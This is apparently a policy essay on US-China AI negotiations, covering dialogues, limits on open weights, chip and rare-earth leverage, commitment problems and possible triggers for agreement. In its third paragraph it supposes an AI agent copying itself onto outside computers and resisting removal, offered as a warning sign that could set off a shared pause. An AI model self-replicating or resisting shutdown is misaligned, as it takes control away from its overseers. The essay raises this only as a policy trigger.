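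A dialogue of this kind sets no limits on either country, so neither would lose much by joining or leaving. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers the lack of limits acceptable for now. It argued in July that getting each country to build AI more safely matters far more than getting both to agree to do the same things, and it favoured limited sharing of information about emerging threats. The risk is that regular meetings let both governments tell the public they are acting while their companies go on as before.

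Both governments might accept a narrow joint rule against publishing the weights of models with strong hacking skills, because each is moving towards such a rule separately. MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that the United States already uses export controls to decide which American models the public may have, and that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. Each government fears that the other will use its rival's models to attack that rival's networks, so both have their own reasons to keep such models closed.

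A narrow dialogue could also prepare a limit for later use. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposed shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Officials might agree, for example, that if an AI agent in either country copied itself onto outside computers and resisted removal, both countries would stop training runs above a set size for 60 days. Neither government would give up anything today, and neither could know whose laboratory would trigger the pause. But the government of the country where the incident happened would have a strong reason not to report it.

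### Chips against rare earths

Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, which go into cars, drones and missiles. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, Beijing began to require export licences for several rare earths as American tariffs on most Chinese imports climbed to 147.6% (The Wire China, *Trump’s Board of Trade Move Signals the U.S. has Given Up*, 2026). Within weeks Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for lack of magnets. Trump lowered the tariffs. Beijing announced much broader controls that October and suspended them when Trump and Xi agreed a truce.

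Each country can therefore hurt the other's AI industry, though at different speeds. The timings below are rough judgements.

| What a government could cut off | Who controls it | When it would hurt | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | United States | Within days | Years |
| New AI chips | United States and Taiwan | Within months, since installed chips keep working | Several years |
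| Chipmaking machines and memory | United States and its allies | Within a year or more | Possibly a decade for the best machines |
| Rare earths and magnets | China | Within weeks or months, as stocks run out | Several years |
| Parts for data centres | China | Within months | One to three years |

China can do more damage across the whole American economy in a short confrontation, but the United States can probably do more damage to Chinese AI over several years. American AI is also exposed to Chinese pressure because its data centres contain many Chinese parts, as Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV. Selling those parts matters to China too, because its component makers have earned a great deal from the American building boom, according to Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*.

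Chinese officials say publicly that they have no interest in American chips. The same article reported that Chinese analysts privately admit their AI companies would suffer greatly without the chips, and worry that China has few ways to respond. But they believe the rare-earth threat taught Beijing how to intimidate Trump. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, the former ambassador Michael McFaul judged that China depends more on the outside world than the United States depends on China, but he also estimated that cutting ties would cost the US economy over $1 trillion in lost sales over a decade.

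American threats are less believable when officials disagree about carrying them out. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) described months of argument before Bessent got the November chip rule, which came out hours before he and Trump left for Asia. The rule gave him more leverage in talks with He on safety protocols and model testing. Trump has been reluctant to personally confront Xi over AI, and Rhodium Group thought fear of Chinese retaliation would probably keep Washington from committing fully to either tighter controls or a trade-off. American trade threats have also failed against a much closer partner. In 1993 the Clinton administration gave Japan ten months to accept numerical targets for American exports, and dropped the demand eighteen months later.

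China's suspension of its rare-earth controls ends on 10 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*, and data centres that already rent large numbers of chips to Chinese companies need American licences by mid-February. The two governments could extend the suspension and the licence deadline together and attach an AI commitment. That commitment would probably be small, such as a definition of a reportable incident, since each side would be giving up a threat it could revive within weeks. The Trump administration has also tried to keep chips out of ordinary bargaining. The Board of Trade it proposed in May would identify goods the two countries could trade even when relations were bad, and would list advanced chips among the exceptions.

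### Why today's promise may not last

Even terms that suit both governments in 2027 could fail if one of them expects to be much stronger by 2029. Political scientists call this a commitment problem because the government that expects to grow stronger cannot guarantee that it will keep to the terms later, and the other government knows this.

Suppose the two countries are contesting something worth 1 unit a year for ten years, and China expects to secure 40% of it, or 4 units in total, by racing now. Washington offers the same 40% in return for restraint. But after two years, American AI would be far enough ahead for Washington to cut China's share to 10% safely. China would then get only 0.8 units over the last eight years, so it would need 3.2 in the first two to match what it expects from racing. Only 2 units are available in those years, so no deal is possible. If the shift took six years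 instead, China would need 3.6 units over those six years, which Washington could provide by offering 60% a year. As this invented example illustrates, a rapid shift in power can prevent a bargain that both sides would otherwise want.

Washington has the same problem in reverse. If it sold China two million chips in return for a limit, Beijing could use them to catch up and then leave the agreement. Ordinary exit clauses offer little protection, because the American lead in AI is roughly six months and a country can withdraw from a treaty in that time. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the superpowers signed alongside the interim agreement of 1972, allowed either to withdraw on six months' notice, as the United States did in 2002.

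Each government's record gives the other reason to doubt its commitments. American policy on selling chips to China has changed direction four times since April 2025. In January 2020, China promised to buy an additional $200 billion of American goods and services over two years, but according to the economist Chad Bown, it bought none of that additional amount.

Automated AI research makes all of this worse if it produces the sudden advantage Amodei expects. Rhodium Group called the speed of AI's effects the fundamental question in the debate over controls, because the case for strict controls is much weaker if the effects arrive gradually. Speed also matters for an agreement. Gradual change gives governments time to notice cheating and respond, but a government that expects one laboratory to pull ahead within months will put little trust in any promise. Slowing AI down would therefore make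 later promises easier to believe, but governments would have to make the first agreement while progress was still fast.

A stronger country can sometimes reassure a weaker one by limiting itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States should do this in its own interest, since a rival that expected American AI to overwhelm it might start a preventive war. It notes that during the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory. The AI equivalent might be a published limit on military use of the newest models, or a delay that Chinese inspectors could confirm. Such gestures reduce fear only if they are hard to reverse, so a law or a dismantled data centre would reassure China more than a statement by the president.

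### What might change the calculation

How either government would react to new circumstances is a matter of judgement. Three possibilities seem most likely to matter.

A serious accident could make both governments value limits more, but much would depend on whose model caused it. After the missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow agreed to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within ten months, but took almost ten years to limit missile launchers. If an American model caused the accident, Beijing might conclude that American companies were the problem. If a Chinese model did, Schaefer expected Beijing to rethink its support for open weights, but also to close itself off and hide what had happened, as it did early in the COVID-19 pandemic. An agreement would probably be most likely after an accident that damaged both countries and that neither could blame on the other.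 Even then, a rule on agents or on publishing weights seems more likely than a cap on training.

Beijing would find equal limits easier to sign if the two countries were closer to parity. Rhodium Group expects the American advantage in compute to fall to between three and five times by 2030 if Washington takes a more transactional approach. Under strict enforcement it could be between five and 17 times, depending mostly on whether Chinese factories succeed. If they do, strict enforcement would keep the advantage at five times instead of three, which adds about two months to the American lead by the earlier formula. If they struggle, it would keep the advantage at 17 times instead of five, which adds more than five months. American leverage is therefore likely to last longest if China's chip industry disappoints, but Beijing would then also find an equal ceiling hardest to reach. Closer parity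 also brings a risk, because evenly matched rivals are the most tempted to cut corners before they agree on anything.

Domestic pressure is already changing American policy. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* predicted that Congress would attach more export controls to the annual defence bill in December. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and many voters are hostile to the AI industry. Chinese analysts told the Hindustan Times' correspondent that if American politicians slow their own companies, they expect them to slow China to match by cutting off chips, so that nobody can accuse them of handing over the lead. ChinaTalk has argued that the United States could regulate its companies without a deal and probably stay ahead, which makes this path more tempting.

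An imposed slowdown could allow some time for safety work. It would leave Chinese companies free to catch up by any available means, and it would give Beijing a reason to use its rare-earth controls. It could also give Washington something to trade, if Congress wrote the new controls so that a president could relax them in return for a verified limit. Congress has leaned toward restricting the president instead. The AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee approved in January 2026, would give both chambers 30 days to review and possibly block chip sales, so either party's majority could slow such a bargain. The bill would also forbid exports of any chip more powerful than the H200.
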